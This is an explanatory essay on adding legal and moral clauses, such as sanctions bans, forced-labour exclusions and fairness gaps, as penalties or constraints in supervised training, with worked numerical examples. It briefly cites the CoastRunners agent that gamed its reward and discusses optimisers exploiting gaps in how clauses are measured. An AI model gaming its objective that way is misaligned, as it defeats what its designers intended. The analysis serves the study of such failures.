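# Ethical and legal constraints as penalties in supervised learning, and the limits of treating ethics as error to be minimised

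## What supervised training minimises and where an ethical clause can enter

Supervised learning builds a computer model from examples that come with the desired answer. Training adjusts the model to reduce one number, the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the desired ones. Engineers who want the model to respect a law or a moral requirement can try to add a penalty to the loss for breaking it. A trading system, for instance, might incur a penalty whenever it buys shares in a company that uses forced labour. This raises technical questions, such as how to measure a breach and how heavily to weigh it. It also raises the philosophical question of whether a moral prohibition is still a prohibition once it has become one penalty among others. The answers to both kinds of question depend on the arithmetic of training.

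### Forecasts, errors and gradient descent

A model is a formula that turns input facts into an output, using adjustable numbers called parameters. A labelled example pairs some facts with the right answer, called the label. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) lists financial trading strategies among the applications of supervised learning. Trading is a convenient case because the labels come from market data. The facts might be a company's recent share prices at the start of a month, and the label would be the return on its shares over that month.

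Take a very small model with one parameter, φ. Its input is a signal computed from recent prices, and its forecast of the return is φ times the signal. With φ set to 2, it produces these forecasts for three companies:

| Company | Signal | Forecast return | Actual return | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4% | 5% | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2% | 0% | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6% | 7% | 1 |

The squared error is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, in percentage points. Squaring makes misses in either direction add to the loss and gives large misses disproportionate weight. The forecast for B is off by twice as much as the forecast for A, so its squared error is four times as large. The average loss is (1 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 2. In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) call this average the empirical risk and define training as the numerical search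 for parameters that minimise it.

The usual search method is gradient descent. The procedure computes the slope of the average loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as φ rises a little, and then moves φ a small step downhill:

new φ = old φ − (learning rate × slope)

At φ = 2 the slope is −2, so increasing φ slightly would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step raises φ to 2.1 and lowers the average loss to about 1.85. Further steps bring φ to about 2.21, where the slope is zero and the average loss is 1.79, the lowest this model can reach on these examples.

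Training a neural network works the same way, with a very large number of parameters and a slope for each. Peyré (2025) explains in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* that mathematicians understand well why the method converges when the output depends linearly on the parameters, as it does here, but much less well why it works for deep networks. Peyré also points out that language models learn to predict the next word by minimising a sum of exactly this form, so the procedure is not specific to finance.

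A flexible model can match its training examples closely and still forecast badly on new ones, a failure known as overfitting. Engineers check for it on examples kept out of training, and they often guard against it by regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that doesn't measure forecasting error. A common choice is the sum of the squared parameters multiplied by a weight. If the fund adds 0.5 × φ² to the average loss above, the lowest point moves from φ = 2.21 back to φ = 2, and the forecasting part of the loss goes back up from 1.79 to 2. Duarte and colleagues describe this as a deliberate bias, which engineers accept because it makes the model less sensitive to accidents in the data. An ethical penalty is added to the loss in the same way. Designers were giving up some accuracy for another aim, at a rate they chose, long before anyone tried to train models for ethics.

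### A fund with two clauses

Suppose a fund has $12 million to invest in these companies. Its decision rule, the step that turns forecasts into purchases, divides the money in proportion to the forecasts. That puts $4 million in A, $2 million in B and $6 million in C.

The fund is also meant to respect two clauses. The legal clause forbids securities on a sanctions list, which includes C. The moral clause forbids investment in firms that use forced labour, as B does. Two thirds of the money is therefore in companies the fund should not own.

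Training does not correct this. As φ rises from 2 to 2.21, all three forecasts grow by the same factor, so their proportions don't change and $6 million remains in the sanctioned company. The amount stays exactly the same because the model has only one parameter. Training a larger network would change the allocation, but only in response to returns. Moving the sanction from C to A, or lifting it altogether, would leave every squared error in the table unchanged.

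More data and a better network would not help either. Duarte and colleagues show that under squared error, a perfectly flexible model with unlimited data would forecast the average return given the inputs. The formula for that average has no term for whether an investment is permitted. Adding a company's sanctions status as an input would not solve this, because the network would learn to use it as another predictor of the return. If sanctioned shares had tended to recover after a first fall, the network would learn to forecast higher returns for them.

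The gap also exists outside trading. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) gives the example of a model that classifies loan applicants by creditworthiness. The model's accuracy is a proxy for the lender's goal, which the paper describes as "efficient loan allocations that abide by legal and moral norms".

A price history does not show whether sanctions law permits a trade. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which maintains the American sanctions lists, issued a notice in June 2021 naming Chinese military-industrial companies whose publicly traded securities US persons may not buy or sell (OFAC, 2021). Yet according to OFAC's FAQ page, *Chinese Military Companies Sanctions*, a securities exchange run by US persons may still handle trades in these securities, so it can lawfully process a purchase that is unlawful for the buyer. The lists also change. OFAC's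 *Cyber-related and Transnational Criminal Organizations Designations; Cuba Designations; Publication of Cuba-related Determination* (2026), dated 5 November 2026, contains additions that could not have appeared as listings in data a fund collected that October.

### Losses built from financial results

Some trading systems choose holdings directly, without first making a forecast. In *Deep Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2020) argue that a network with a low prediction loss need not yield the best portfolio, because prediction loss does not measure what the investor earns. They instead train a network to output holdings that raise the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies). A portfolio that earns 2% a month with a standard deviation of 1% has a ratio of 2, so it ranks above one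 that earns 3% with a standard deviation of 3%, which has a ratio of 1.

The network's last layer, softmax, turns arbitrary raw scores into shares of the portfolio. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so every share is positive and the shares add up to one. Raw scores of 1, 0 and 2 for A, B and C become shares of roughly 24%, 9% and 67%. Zhang and colleagues tested the system on four index funds, covering US shares, bonds, commodities and market volatility, from 2011 to April 2020. At a low assumed trading cost, the system reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.86, against 1.23 for the best method they compared it with. At ten times that cost, some simple fixed allocations performed nearly as well.

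Khubiyev, Semenov and colleagues (2026), in *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading*, compared the two kinds of loss on 61 cryptocurrencies. They trained the same type of network several times and changed only the loss. The network lost 6.03% over the test period when trained with squared error, and gained 16.17% with a loss based on drawdown, the largest fall from an earlier peak. Plain linear regression, which also minimises squared error, gained 29.64%, but with very heavy trading, in a simulation without trading costs, and with some of the worst drawdowns over the full period. That result somewhat complicates their conclusion that minimising prediction error is the wrong aim for a trader. The comparison still supports the narrower point that the same network trained on the same data can behave very differently when the loss changes.

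For the two clauses, the change of loss matters in two ways. One is helpful. The clauses concern what the fund owns, and a network that outputs holdings produces the very thing they forbid, so a penalty can act on it directly. In the forecasting design there is nothing wrong with a forecast of 6% for C. A penalty on the forecast itself could only work by teaching the network to predict C's return wrongly. (A fund can get round this by computing its loss on the holdings that result from the forecasts, provided the decision rule is smooth enough for slopes to pass back through it. Khubiyev and colleagues use a rule of that kind.)

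The other, unwelcome effect is that a loss based on profit can reward breaking the clauses, whereas squared error neither rewards nor penalises it. In the month shown in the table, the fund made $620,000, of which $420,000 came from the sanctioned company, C. Training on that month's profit alone would shift the whole $12 million into C, for a profit of $840,000.

### Four places for a clause

A designer who wants the fund to respect its clauses can act at four points:

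- In the data and labels, the fund can drop B and C from the training examples or give them labels that make them look unattractive.
- In the loss, it can add a penalty that grows with the amount of money in B and C.
- As a limit on training, it can demand parameters that keep the money in B and C below a stated level, whatever the profit.
- In the decision rule, it can leave the network alone and strike B and C from the purchases that the rule may make.

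Trading systems already contain ordinary financial requirements, which their designers handle in different ways. Khubiyev and colleagues want their system to trade neither too much nor too little, so they add a penalty to the loss when average daily turnover, the total change in positions, leaves the band between 0.3 and 1.0. The penalty discourages leaving the band but doesn't prevent it. They also require that bets on rising and falling prices cancel out and that total exposure stay under a cap, and they build these requirements into the step that converts scores into positions, where no parameter setting can break them. Zhang and colleagues do the same with the rule that portfolio shares must be positive and add up to one. In these two systems, at least, the designers put matters of degree in the loss and built requirements without exceptions into the structure. A ban on sanctioned securities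 looks much more like a requirement without exceptions.

The model's structure has to match the clause, though. Softmax gives every asset a share above zero. A penalty can reduce C's share to a thousandth of a per cent, but mathematically it cannot reduce it to zero while C remains among the outputs, and a ban on any purchase of C prohibits even that small share.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning

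Many experiments on how trained systems handle rules use reinforcement learning, in which a system, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Barto and Dietterich's *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* illustrates this with a person walking around to find a mobile phone signal. The phone shows how strong the signal is at the current spot but not where it is stronger, so the person has to try different places. In a supervised version, someone would supply a set of locations, each paired with the spot where reception is best.

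Barto and Dietterich draw two distinctions from this. A supervised learner receives its examples from a fixed source, while a reinforcement learner chooses what to try next. The supervised learner also aims for correct predictions across all the examples, while the reinforcement learner seeks the action that yields the highest reward. Treating small losses as large rewards turns any supervised task into a reinforcement task, but the reverse conversion is not generally possible.

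A network that outputs holdings is a borderline case of supervised learning, because it has no labels that give the correct portfolio. But past prices show what every company's shares returned, including those the fund never bought, so training can score any portfolio without trying it in the market, as long as the fund is too small to move prices. If an agent's own orders move prices, past prices don't show what a different portfolio would have returned.

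Both methods optimise a number. A designer can add a penalty to a loss or subtract one from a reward, and anything left out of the number has no influence on training. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, suggests that it may be hard to guarantee respect for rights in agents guided mainly by an optimisation function. He is writing about reinforcement learning, but his concern is with the function, so it also applies to a loss.

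Supervised training does not involve a reinforcement learner's search through actions. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to score highly by circling for points and crashing into obstacles, without finishing the race. A network that outputs holdings can also exploit a badly measured clause, for example by moving money from C into a company that the measure wrongly treats as clean, but it can choose only among the portfolios it is able to output, and these are scored on a fixed record of the past. An agent that places orders and sees the results can find sequences of moves that nobody had thought to measure. When such an agent breaks a rule, the cause may be the number it was optimising or its freedom to search. Only the first is present when a fund fits a forecaster to old prices.

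## Turning a legal or moral clause into a measured violation

Penalties and limits both act on a number, so before a clause can be added to training, someone has to write a violation measure, a function that scores how far an output breaks the clause. For the fund's legal clause, the obvious measure is the money it holds in sanctioned securities. The fund put $6 million into C, so its violation is 6, in millions of dollars. The clause about forced labour is harder to measure, because someone must first decide which companies it covers. The number can come from a list of forbidden things, a formula computed over many decisions, or a recogniser, a second model trained on labelled examples to tell whether behaviour breaks a clause.

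### Lists, and rules that turn on intent

A list suits a clause that names what it forbids, because two people who check the same portfolio by hand will agree. The designer still has to choose a unit. If the measure counts dollars, every dollar moved out of C lowers the violation, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. But it also treats a $6 million holding as six thousand times worse than a $1,000 one, though the ban covers both. A yes-or-no measure, which equals 1 if the fund holds any C and 0 if it holds none, is closer to the law. But it stays at 1 while the holding falls from $6 million to a single dollar, so gradient descent cannot use it.

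Lists can miss violations. If the clause extends to indirect holdings, a list of company names will not catch an index fund that owns C. Sanctions lists at least have an official text on any given day, but a list of firms that use forced labour contains only the cases somebody has discovered and reported. A company that hides its abuses well therefore gets the same zero as one that commits none.

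Some rules depend on intent, so a list cannot capture them. A trader who places a large order and cancels it seconds later may have changed her mind, or she may have wanted only to move the price, a form of market manipulation called spoofing. The order record can be identical in both cases. A formula or a recogniser can use outward signs of intent, such as a habit of cancelling large orders whenever the price has moved, but these signs will flag some innocent traders and miss some careful manipulators.

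### Formulas for gaps between groups

Other clauses concern a pattern across many decisions. A bank may reject one applicant for good reasons and still, over a year, turn down far more people from one ethnic group than from another. Researchers have written many formulas for such patterns, and Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, define two of the most common. Demographic parity compares approval rates among all applicants in each group. Equality of opportunity compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. In both cases the violation is a subtraction:

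gap = approval rate in group X − approval rate in group Y

The choice between them can change the size of the measured violation. Suppose groups X and Y have 100 applicants each, and the bank approves exactly those who would repay, 50 in X and 25 in Y. Under equality of opportunity the gap is zero, because every applicant who would repay gets a loan. Under demographic parity it is 25 percentage points. The bank could close that gap only by rejecting people who would repay or approving people who would not. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) points out that such conflicts are common among group formulas.

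Designers usually allow some gap between groups. American discrimination law has a rule of thumb, the 80% rule, that the lower selection rate should be at least 80% of the higher one, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) shows how to write this as a tolerance on the ratio. A bank that approves 80% of one group and 60% of the other has a ratio of 0.75 and fails. It could pass by raising the second group's rate to 64%, but also by cutting the first group's rate to 75%.

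Group formulas don't account for how a decision affects the person who receives it. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* gives the example of a rejection that does more harm to a member of a disadvantaged group than to someone better off. The standard formulas count both as one rejection. The size of the gap between groups also depends on what the designer counts. In an example from *Yielding Fairness* (2026), a paper on ranking systems, each of two groups has two candidates, and in each group one decision, worth 1, is open to objection. The total value at stake is 2 in one group and 4 in the other, so the objections cover half of one group's value and a quarter of the other's. If the designer counts candidates instead, the objections cover half of each group and the gap disappears.

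A gap also doesn't show whether anyone intended to discriminate. Income differences can cause a gap even when nobody is prejudiced, and a prejudiced loan officer can leave no gap if other errors happen to cancel out hers.

### Why training needs a surrogate

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a score and the bank approves everyone who scores above zero. Raising an applicant's score from −2 to −1 doesn't change the decision, so it doesn't change the gap in approval rates. The gap changes only when an applicant crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. Its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is therefore zero almost everywhere, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Designers instead train with a surrogate, a smooth function that stands in for the true measure.

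The simplest surrogate drops the threshold and compares average scores. Take five qualified applicants from each group:

- Group X has scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4.
- Group Y has scores of 1, 1, 1, −1 and −2.

Both averages are zero, so the surrogate reports no violation. Yet the bank approves four of the five in X and three of the five in Y, a true gap of 20 points. Now let the model add the same amount to everyone's score:

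| Added to every score | X approved | Y approved | True gap | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 80% | 100% | −20 points | 0 |

The surrogate stays at zero while the advantage shifts from one group to the other. Lohaus and colleagues proved that adding a constant to every score never changes the linear surrogates in two well-known methods of the time, though it can greatly change the true gap.

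They also found that these surrogates fail worst with flexible models. They trained models of varying complexity on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, under tighter and looser fairness limits. For complex models, the limit made no difference to the true gap. The example above, where a single score of −4 offsets four approvals, shows why. A flexible model can satisfy the surrogate by pushing a few people's scores far up or down, with little loss of accuracy, while leaving nearly all its decisions unchanged.

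SearchFair, the method Lohaus and colleagues propose, adds a weighted surrogate to the loss during training but measures the outcome by the true gap. With a weight of 0 the model typically favours one group, and with a weight of 1 it typically favours the other. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with the weight, so some weight in between must bring it to zero. SearchFair finds that weight by repeatedly halving the search interval. On six datasets it reached gaps close to zero. Apart from a trivial model that gives everybody the same answer, only one of the five comparison methods did as well. The guarantee covers the gap on the data at hand, so the gap may differ for new applicants.

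Later work has mostly tried to build better surrogates. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) traces much of the trouble to people whose scores lie far from the threshold, like the applicant at −4, and proposes an S-shaped function that caps how much any one person can contribute. The sigmoid, an ordinary S-shaped function, turns a score of 1 into 0.73 and a score of −4 into 0.02. Applied to the ten applicants, it gives a gap of about 7 points, which has the right sign but is much too small. Multiplying the scores by five first makes the curve steeper and brings the gap to 19.7, very near the true value. But a steep curve is almost flat away from the threshold, so the slopes that training needs are close to zero for most applicants. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) uses such curves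 despite the harder optimisation problem they create, and works out how far the true violation in the training data can exceed the surrogate. A designer who knows that margin can at least tighten the limit to allow for it.

### Levelling down

On the Adult dataset, the models that achieved demographic parity were close to the trivial model that gives everybody the same answer. Their true parity gap was zero, not an artefact of a faulty surrogate, yet they were nearly useless. Optimising an exact measure can therefore still produce the wrong result.

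Consider 100 qualified applicants in each of two groups. The bank approves 80 in X and 60 in Y. It can bring the gap to zero in several ways:

| Approved in X | Approved in Y | Gap | Total approved | Shortfall below 70 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 20 | 140 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 160 | 0 |

In the second row, twenty people in X lose loans they would have repaid and nobody in Y gains one, which philosophers call levelling down. The gap formula gives that row the same perfect score as the last, where twenty people gain loans and nobody loses one. Which row training reaches depends on the rest of the loss. If the bank has poor data on group Y, the model may be unable to find more good borrowers in Y without also approving many bad ones. In that case, rejecting people in X closes the gap with a smaller increase in the rest of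 the loss.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that this is a widespread fault in the field. Its main example is medical screening. If a system finds fewer cancers in one group, a designer can equalise the detection rates by missing more cancers in the other. The paper traces the fault to formulas that reward equality alone and to the usual methods of enforcing them, which raise one group's rate and lower the other's. It accepts that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but objects that researchers adopt it by default, without arguing for it. It proposes requiring a minimum acceptable rate for every group and otherwise making the system as accurate as possible.

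The last column of the table applies this idea with a floor of 70. Levelling down now doubles the violation from 10 to 20, whereas before it removed the violation. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a toolkit that lets users set such floors. For instance, they can require an image classifier to detect at least 70% of true cases in every group. Another option is intended to stop any group's selection rate from falling.

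One of several replies to the proposal concerns scarcity. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) asks why, if rejection is the harm, a lender doesn't simply select everyone. Usually the lender can't. If the bank has money for only 140 of these loans, equality means 70 in each group, so ten people in X must lose for ten in Y to gain. The budget forces that loss. Cutting X to 60 would leave twenty loans unused, which the bank could avoid.

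A floor also allows some levelling down, since the bank could cut X from 80 to 70 without breaching it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) prevents this by combining equality with a separate baseline for each group, below which its outcome may not fall. *Yielding Fairness* likewise looks for changes that do not raise any group's level of objections. With baselines of 80 and 60, equality requires raising Y. But if the bank has only 140 loans to give, the baselines rule out equality and make the gap of 20 permanent, which protects the group that started ahead.

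Another reply, from *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), is that "levelling up" doesn't specify which quantity must exceed the minimum, just as egalitarianism doesn't specify what people should have equal amounts of. For example, a bank could guarantee each group a 70% approval rate but charge one of them ruinous interest.

Philosophers argued about levelling down long before computer scientists did. Most egalitarians answer that equality is one good among several, so cutting X to 60 improves things in one respect but makes them worse overall. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, replies that the objection still leaves very little room for inequality to matter, at least on one measure of how bad it is. A loss with a penalty has the same structure. Suppose each rejected qualified applicant adds 1 to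 the loss and each point of gap adds some weight λ. The original allocation then has a loss of 60 + 20λ, and the levelled-down one has a loss of 80. When λ is above 1, the levelled-down allocation has the lower loss, so training favours it. A designer who never wants that result must keep λ at or below 1, however much she cares about equality, or change the measure.

*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) explains the general difficulty through the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A fairness formula may be a useful warning sign in an audit, where a 20-point gap prompts someone to ask what went wrong. Training a model to satisfy the same formula assumes that the formula will still measure fairness once it becomes a target, and levelling down shows that this assumption can fail.

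### Moral judgment as a label

Many moral requirements are not defined by a list or formula. A designer can instead collect human verdicts on examples and train a model to predict them, which turns ethics into another supervised learning task.

*Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, the best-known dataset of this kind. It has over 130,000 examples on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Most are short scenarios written by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For everyday morality, workers described one action that was clearly wrong and a similar one that was not, and the model had to tell them apart. For well-being, they ranked events by pleasantness, and the model had to produce scores in the same order. The language models of the time, such as BERT, did only moderately well. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped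 that better models might one day help to steer chatbots or select good actions in reinforcement learning.

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, which brought the idea to the public. It was a language model trained on about 1.7 million crowd judgments, and it returned a moral verdict on any situation a user typed in. The models from both projects are now outdated, and neither project made moral prediction an agreed test. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) wrote that the field still had no accepted standard for how ethical a system is.

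The way Hendrycks and colleagues made their labels determines what a score on ETHICS means. Several workers relabelled each scenario, and the researchers discarded scenarios with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing, and their annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. These choices were sensible for a clean test, and the paper is open about them, describing the task as predicting widespread moral judgments. A model that makes no errors on this test has therefore matched the majority view of these annotators on scenarios where most of them agreed.

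Keeping the disputed cases creates a different problem. Suppose ten people judge whether a mining company's treatment of indebted workers amounts to forced labour, and six say yes. A model trained on the individual votes with squared error will learn to output 0.6 for cases like this one. If the fund uses that output as its violation measure, it treats the company as 60% of a full violation. But 0.6 is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator would say yes, not a measure of how badly the workers are treated. A mild case of undisputed forced labour would therefore score higher than a terrible case that the annotators disagreed about.

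Labels can capture intent only when the examples contain evidence of it. In one ETHICS scenario, a woman gets too much change from a clerk and "knowingly" leaves, and that word establishes her intent. The dataset also assumes that the text contains all the relevant information, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though the speaker might be a firefighter. Order books and share prices contain no statement of intent, and they also reflect legitimate actions that look like violations.

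### Can a score measure how ethical a system is?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can do this. A benchmark is a dataset plus a way of scoring models against it, and the score is meaningful only if the dataset contains right answers. Their main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The data record the players' stated preferences, and inferring from them how a car ought to act would derive an "ought" from an "is". A high score would show only that the car's choices matched those preferences.

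LaCroix and Luccioni argue that better labels would solve this only if there are moral facts for the labels to match. Many philosophers reject that position, known as moral realism, but engineers who build ethics benchmarks take it for granted. LaCroix and Luccioni cite a finding that, on average, 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. For an ordinary label, such as "cat" on a photograph of a dog, everyone knows what being wrong means, but people dispute what it means for a moral label.

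They add an argument that applies even if moral realism is true. No dataset covers the world's endless rare situations, which in ethics may be the most serious ones. They conclude that researchers should talk about values, which obviously belong to someone, and should state whose values a system is meant to follow.

The conclusion goes further than the premises support. Because realism is contested, nobody is entitled to assume that a benchmark measures ethics, but it doesn't follow that no benchmark could. Rare cases are a problem for every benchmark, including those for translation and driving, and people usually infer that the test is incomplete rather than impossible. The practical advice is better supported. A fund can report that its recogniser agrees with its own ethics committee on 94 of 100 companies, and that claim is clear and can be checked whether or not realism is true. The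 sanctions clause doesn't have this problem, because an official text supplies the right answers.

*Can Machine Learning be Moral?* (Sicart, Shklovski and Jones, 2021) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the fact that people produce the labels. It argues that supervised learning is the only ethically defensible kind of machine learning, because only there must people look at the data, decide what each example is and answer for the decision. It compares the labeller to a teacher, who is responsible for how the pupils learn. It objects to methods that learn without labels because they leave no one in the training process who could be held to account.

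This is an argument about responsibility, so it doesn't really contradict LaCroix and Luccioni. A committee can answer for its labels and still be wrong. The argument also covers fewer cases than it seems to. Sicart and colleagues reject mass labelling on Mechanical Turk, which was how Hendrycks and colleagues produced most of ETHICS. The labels in the fund's forecasting model are share returns, which come from the market and involve no moral reflection. Sicart and colleagues' case for supervised learning would apply to a forced-labour recogniser whose labels come from a few named people with time to think, but hardly at all to the forecaster.

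### Explicit rules and their edges

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, make the most ambitious case for using learned judgment instead of lists of rules. They first compare machine learning systems to companies, since both try to maximise a quantity, such as reward or profit, within constraints. They argue that when the constraints are explicit rules, the best solution tends to lie right at the edge of what the rules allow.

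For linear programs, in which the objective and all the constraints are straight-line functions, this is a theorem: if there is a best solution, there is one at a corner of the permitted region. Suppose the law allowed the fund to hold up to $2 million of C, and the fund wanted the most profit from its $12 million at the returns given earlier, 5% on A, nothing on B and 7% on C. It would put $2 million in C, the legal maximum, and $10 million in A, for a profit of $640,000. Each further million moved from A to C would add $20,000, so the fund would gain if the limit were higher. LaCroix and Bengio apply the same test to companies. They reason that a firm that could earn more without some regulation must already be operating at the edge of one, and they take corporate lobbying as strong evidence that firms could earn more without some regulations.

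When a solution lies at the edge of what the rules allow, small mistakes in the rules have large effects. Say the list omits a subsidiary of C whose shares return 6.9%. The best portfolio then puts $2 million in C and the remaining $10 million, most of the fund, in the subsidiary.

LaCroix and Bengio draw on the theory of deep learning to question whether writing more rules would help. Many neural networks are built from linear pieces, so in principle one could rewrite such a network as a set of explicit rules, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network. They take this as a sign that intuitive knowledge, which people have but can't spell out, does not fit into a manageable set of rules. Practical experience supports this, since systems with hand-written rules did poorly at recognising images and translating text, and learned systems did far better. If moral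 judgment is also intuitive knowledge, then what they call implicit specifications should capture it better than explicit ones.

They then apply the lesson to law. Canadian accounting standards state principles and leave room for judgment, while American ones rely more on detailed rules. Drivers in Canada generally treat 102 km/h in a 100 km/h zone as acceptable because they follow the purpose of the limit. Such principles are harder to evade, but people have to apply them because no program can check them.

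The best solution to a linear program lies on the edge of the permitted region, but this isn't always true of other problems. LaCroix and Bengio concede that non-convex problems, those with several separate peaks, may have their best solution well inside the region. They answer that engineers often solve such problems through convex or linear approximations. But the best solution to a convex problem can also lie inside the region. For example, if the fund also subtracts a charge for risk, equal to 0.01 times the square of its holding in C (both in millions of dollars), its best holding is $1 million, half the legal limit. In a convex problem, the best permitted option is sure to lie on the boundary if the most profitable option overall breaks a rule. This applies to the fund without the risk charge, because it would make the most profit by putting everything in C.

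The test is even less reliable for companies, because when profit has several separate peaks, a firm can gain from the removal of a rule without being close to breaking it. For example, a bank that lends lawfully might earn more by laundering money. It would then profit from the repeal of the laundering laws, even though its present business may be nowhere near breaking them.

A learned recogniser that scores companies from 0 to 1 also has a cutoff, the highest score the fund accepts, and a network trained for profit will move money towards companies that score just under it. The exponential number of pieces that lets a network represent subtle judgments also means nobody can read through them to find the mistakes, whereas a missing name on a list is easy to spot once someone thinks to look. The successes in vision and translation came in fields with abundant examples and broad agreement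 about the right answers, but Hendrycks and colleagues got agreement on ETHICS by discarding the cases where people differed. A recogniser trained that way has learned only from clear cases, and optimisation will push the fund towards the unclear ones.

LaCroix and Bengio's remedies rely on people, such as auditors who would assess a company's effect on society. Auditors can't assess a portfolio at every step of gradient descent, so a recogniser has to do it instead. But the fund can show its auditors the final portfolios from training, add their verdicts to the labelled examples and retrain the recogniser. This adds labels near the edge, where the first set had fewest, although each round of training may expose a new weakness in the recogniser.

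## Adding the clause as a penalty and choosing its weight

Once the fund can measure a violation, it can multiply the measure by a weight, λ, and add the result to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × violation

The task loss is whatever the system minimised before the penalty was added, such as squared forecasting error or negative profit. The weight λ is the exchange rate between the violation and the task loss. If the task loss is negative profit in dollars and the violation is the number of dollars held in C, then with λ = 0.03, holding another dollar of C lowers the total loss only if it adds more than three cents of profit. A fund with several clauses uses a separate penalty term and weight for each.

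The effect of a weight depends on the units of the task loss and the penalty. If a designer restates returns as percentages instead of fractions, the task loss is multiplied by 100, and the same λ gives the penalty a hundredth of its previous relative influence. Copying a weight from another system is therefore unsafe even when both enforce the same clause.

### Linear, hinge and quadratic penalties

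Take the fund's holding in one barred security and write it as a share w of the whole fund, so that w = 0.20 means $2.4 million out of $12 million. The fund cannot hold less than nothing, so w ≥ 0. It expects the security to return r more than cash, and it charges itself (a/2)w² for the risk of concentrating its money. Without a penalty, training minimises

−rw + (a/2)w²

Let r = 0.08 and a = 0.4. The slope is −r + aw, which reaches zero at w = r/a = 0.20.

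A linear penalty adds λw, so the slope becomes −r + λ + aw and the best holding is (r − λ)/a, or zero if that is negative. The penalty acts like a tax, because the fund behaves as though the security's return had dropped from r to r − λ. A quadratic penalty adds (ρ/2)w², where ρ is its weight, and the best holding becomes r/(a + ρ).

| Penalty | Weight | Holding (w) | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
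| None | 0 | 0.20 | 2,400,000 |
| Linear | λ = 0.03 | 0.125 | 1,500,000 |
| Linear | λ = 0.08 or more | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic | ρ = 0.4 | 0.10 | 1,200,000 |
| Quadratic | ρ = 3.6 | 0.02 | 240,000 |
| Quadratic | ρ = 399.6 | 0.0002 | 2,400 |

The linear penalty removes the holding at a modest weight, while the quadratic one never removes it. A linear penalty adds the same amount for every dollar held. The slope of the quadratic penalty is ρw, which shrinks to zero as w does, so the first dollar of the barred security adds almost no penalty and still earns eight cents. Optimisation theorists call a penalty exact when some finite weight removes the violation completely. Here the linear penalty is exact from λ = 0.08, provided the model can output a holding of zero, which a softmax layer cannot. The same contrast appears in regularisation, where a penalty on squared parameters shrinks them and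 a penalty on their absolute size sets many of them to exactly zero.

Raising ρ until the holding is negligible requires a much smaller learning rate, because gradient descent on a curve like this one converges only if the rate is below 2/(a + ρ). Without a penalty, any rate below 5 works, but at ρ = 399.6 the rate must be below 0.005. A network with a single learning rate would then have to learn the rest of its task in far smaller steps. The quadratic penalty does have the advantage of being smooth everywhere. It also penalises the largest holdings most heavily, which suits a clause when the harm from breaching it grows faster than the amount involved.

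Some clauses permit a certain amount and prohibit only the excess. Designers handle these with a hinge, λ × max(0, w − b), which is zero up to the permitted level b and rises linearly beyond it. If the law allowed the fund to hold 5% of its money in the security, b would be 0.05, and the holding would stop at exactly 0.05 for any λ of 0.06 or more. Squaring the hinge brings back the earlier problem, since with ρ = 3.6 the holding settles at 0.065, above the legal maximum. The designer can compensate by setting b to 0.033 in the formula, but that correction works only for this value of r.

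A hinge at zero also keeps the penalty from rewarding short sales, which are bets that a share price will fall. If the fund may sell short, w can be negative, and so can a plain λw penalty. At λ = 0.10 the fund would hold −0.05, a short position in the sanctioned company that the penalty had made attractive.

### When the temptation grows

Suppose the linear weight is 0.08, just enough to keep the fund out, and the security's expected return then rises from 8% to 12%. The best holding becomes (0.12 − 0.08)/0.4 = 0.10, so the fund puts $1.2 million into a company the law forbids it to own. A fixed linear weight keeps the fund out only while the expected return is no higher than the weight.

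With the quadratic penalty at ρ = 3.6, the holding changes less, from 0.02 to 0.03. This penalty always leaves a small breach, but the breach does not grow suddenly. Using both terms keeps the holding at zero up to a return of 8% and limits it to 0.01 at 12%.

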